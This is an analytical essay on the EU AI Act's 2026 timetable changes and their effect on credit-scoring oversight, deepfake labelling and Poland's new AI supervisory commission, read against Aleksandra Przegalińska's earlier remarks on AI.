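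In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed on the "AI omnibus", a package of amendments to the Act. Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, said in Rzeczpospolita's *Wiceminister cyfryzacji* (2026) that Poland was satisfied with the deal, and that it was more about delay than simplification. Zieliński and Winiecka (2026) point out in *Nowy harmonogram AI Act. Nie wszystkie zmiany poczekają* ("New AI Act Timetable. Not All Changes Will Wait") that the EU made exceptions to the delay for the transparency of digital content and for especially serious abuses.

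| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, and AI literacy for staff | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on the output of AI generators already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
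| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products such as lifts or toys | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

The labelling rules have two dates, which has caused some confusion. People who publish deepfakes have had to disclose them since 2 August, while companies whose generators were already on sale by then got until 2 December to build in marks that software can read. Polish media mostly reported the August date, but Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *AI Act*, a notice from the digital affairs ministry, says AI-made content will be easier to recognise from 2 December.

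The scope of the duty has caused more trouble. Chałas (2026) writes in *Zamieszanie z AI Act* ("Confusion over the AI Act") that social media filled with posts claiming that everything made with AI now needed a label. Some people began labelling almost every publication, while others decided the rules didn't apply to them. Chałas thinks both groups may be wrong.

### Her loan applicant under the Act

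Przegalińska's 2019 example of a loan system that overlooks something relevant, and that nobody at the bank questions, fits the Act unusually well.

The Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so its maker must allow for human oversight. The Act specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The bank must assign oversight to staff with the training and authority to overrule the system, assess in advance how its use could affect people's rights, and tell applicants that it is using such a system. A rejected applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the system's part in the decision.

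This deals with most of her complaint, at least on paper. An employee who has to get through a hundred applications a day may have the authority to overrule the system but not the time. And no rule makes the bank consider the fact that the system left out, so she could receive a clear explanation of a bad decision.

She would also have to wait, because these are among the duties that the omnibus postponed to December 2027. Until then she can rely on the EU's data protection law, which limits decisions made solely by a machine and lets people contest them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The lender then can't defend a refusal by pointing out that a human employee technically signed it.

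### A political deepfake

The Act does less about the harm she put first. Suppose shortly before Poland's 2027 parliamentary election, a video appears in which a candidate seems to admit taking a bribe.

An AI system intended to influence how people vote is high-risk under the Act, but whoever made the video probably used an ordinary video generator, which isn't intended for that. So the main rules that apply are on transparency. The company behind the generator must mark its output in a form that software can detect. A campaign consultant who publishes the video must disclose that it is artificial. A private person who makes it has no such duty, because the Act exempts personal, non-professional use.

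Cieśla described the problem that most viewers never check a video. Machine-readable marks could help, because a platform can look for them automatically and warn everyone. But a forger can remove some marks, or use a generator that never adds them. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, also requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections.

Labelling rules work best on people who weren't trying to deceive anyone. This seems to be the complaint in naTemat's *AI Act każe maszynie się przedstawić* ("The AI Act Makes the Machine Introduce Itself"), whose headline adds that it's a pity the Act doesn't make the machine stop lying. If viewers get used to labels on artificial videos, an unlabelled fake may even look more convincing.

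The rules for text are weaker still. A propaganda site can publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has read it and takes responsibility for it. Cieśla's summary described written material as harder to verify than recordings, so the Act is most lenient on the material that is hardest to check. But without the exemption, newspapers would have to label any article that an editor had improved with a chatbot.

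### How Poland enforces it

Each EU country has to appoint authorities to supervise AI systems on its market. Poland has given the job to a new body, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence. *Building a centralised national AI authority*, a policy brief from the European think tank interface, calls the Polish model one of the most structurally distinctive in the EU, because the new body is the country's only market surveillance authority. Poland missed the August 2025 deadline, as did most member states. By early 2026, only nine of the 27 had officially designated their authorities.

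The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, passed Poland's law on AI systems, *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), on 11 June and sent it to the Senate. While the government was considering the bill, TVP Info reported that the Polish commission would be able to inspect and fine companies, and that some open-source systems would be exempt unless they were high-risk. Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026) reports that by the end of September the commission had a chair, the computer scientist Pamela Krzypkowska, and had started to receive complaints.

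Gov.pl's *Wdrożenie AI Act* ("Implementing the AI Act"), the ministry's slides on the draft law, also promised official interpretations of the rules, both general and for individual companies. These could clear up the sort of confusion Chałas describes. A Social Council of non-governmental organisations, trade unions and businesses was to advise the commission. This might help with Przegalińska's concern about jobs, since unions could formally raise the subject, although they could only give opinions.

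The loan applicant can complain to the new commission, but it can't hold the bank to the high-risk duties until they take effect. For now, she would probably do better to go to the data protection authority.

### What law can leave to others

Przegalińska assigns tasks to legislators, technology companies, employers, universities and ordinary users, but her remarks don't amount to a general scheme for who should govern AI.

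AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and spot its mistakes, is closest to her own work. She leads EUonAIR, an alliance of 16 European institutions that works on bringing AI into higher education. She also gave advice for naTemat's *Połowa Polaków nie nadąża za AI* ("Half of Poles Can't Keep Up with AI"), whose headline quotes her as saying that being irreplaceable is a losing strategy. The article is undated but has a higher article number than her June 2026 interview with the portal. It reports a survey for ClickMeeting, a webinar software company, in which half of Poles said they at least sometimes failed to keep up with AI's development. The figure was similar in every age group, but it was 57% among women and 43% among men.

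The survey measured how people feel, which is a poor guide to what they can do. Someone who follows AI closely may feel further behind than someone who has barely noticed it.

She supports both education and law, and has called for regulation of misinformation. The Act also combines the two, since it has required companies that build or use AI to take steps since February 2025 to make sure their staff understand it well enough. The European Commission proposed in its omnibus to replace this duty with encouragement from governments. That would have mattered commercially to CampusAI, the training company Przegalińska advises, because firms that sell training benefit when it is compulsory. Her interest in education is much older than the company, but the connection is relevant when she recommends training.

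Literacy also has limits. A better-informed loan applicant may realise that the bank's system has ignored something important, but she will still need someone who is obliged to listen to her.

### The Council for the Future

She can influence policy most directly through her seat on the Council for the Future. Under the order in Monitor Polski, the official gazette, the council is to propose how to link start-ups, investors, universities and companies, and how to release data safely for research and business. It is also to suggest ways, including changes to the law, to use public procurement to create demand for innovation.

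Governments could use procurement to regulate AI without a new statute. If a ministry bought only systems whose decisions people could challenge, suppliers would have a reason to build them. But procurement appears in the order as a way to help innovators find customers, and it would be up to the members to suggest such conditions.

It is unclear what Przegalińska has proposed there. Centrum Informacyjne Rządu, the government's press office, lists her among the members who were appointed but missed the conference presenting the council. Some of the other members run technology companies, and one heads WB Group, Poland's largest private defence and technology group, so they have an obvious interest in faster growth. Her membership doesn't show that she shares their priorities, or that she regards the AI Act as one of the barriers to innovation that the council is meant to remove.

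### Too heavy, or too light?

A common objection to the Act is that it burdens European firms, which already trail American and Chinese ones. Standerski made a moderate version of this objection in Rzeczpospolita, saying it was wrong to demand full compliance with complicated duties before the European Commission had issued guidelines on how they would work in practice. That is a good reason to publish the guidelines, and perhaps to wait for them, but it doesn't show that the duties are excessive.

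The broader complaint is harder to assess. American companies have to follow the same rules when they sell in the EU, so the Act doesn't favour them directly. But documentation and testing are harder to afford for a start-up with ten employees than for Google. On the other hand, a bank may be more willing to buy a credit system from an unknown Polish company if the law requires certain tests.

Applied to Przegalińska's loan example, the delay gives banks and their suppliers sixteen more months to prepare, but it also leaves applicants without the Act's protections during that time. Her view of this trade-off is unclear.

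Other critics say the Act does too little about the most capable models. Providers of these models do much of the required testing themselves and don't need a licence to train or release them. The Act's duties also centre on models that companies put on the EU market, so a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use may avoid many of those duties, even though a model that its makers can't control would be dangerous before anyone sold it.

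The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so the Polish commission isn't the main check on them. Krzypkowska doesn't seem very worried about losing control of AI. She told Rzeczpospolita that talk of AI agents taking over was plain anthropomorphism, since people write today's agents, and that nobody should shift responsibility from people to the technology. She is right about responsibility, but people write only part of an agent, and its behaviour also depends on a trained model.

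Her argument resembles Przegalińska's 2019 explanation of why people fear a machine takeover, but that doesn't mean they agree about the law. In the post she wrote with Triantoro, Przegalińska asked whether anyone needs AGI at all. The Act leaves that question to providers, which have to examine the risks of a very powerful model but don't have to show that it is worth building.
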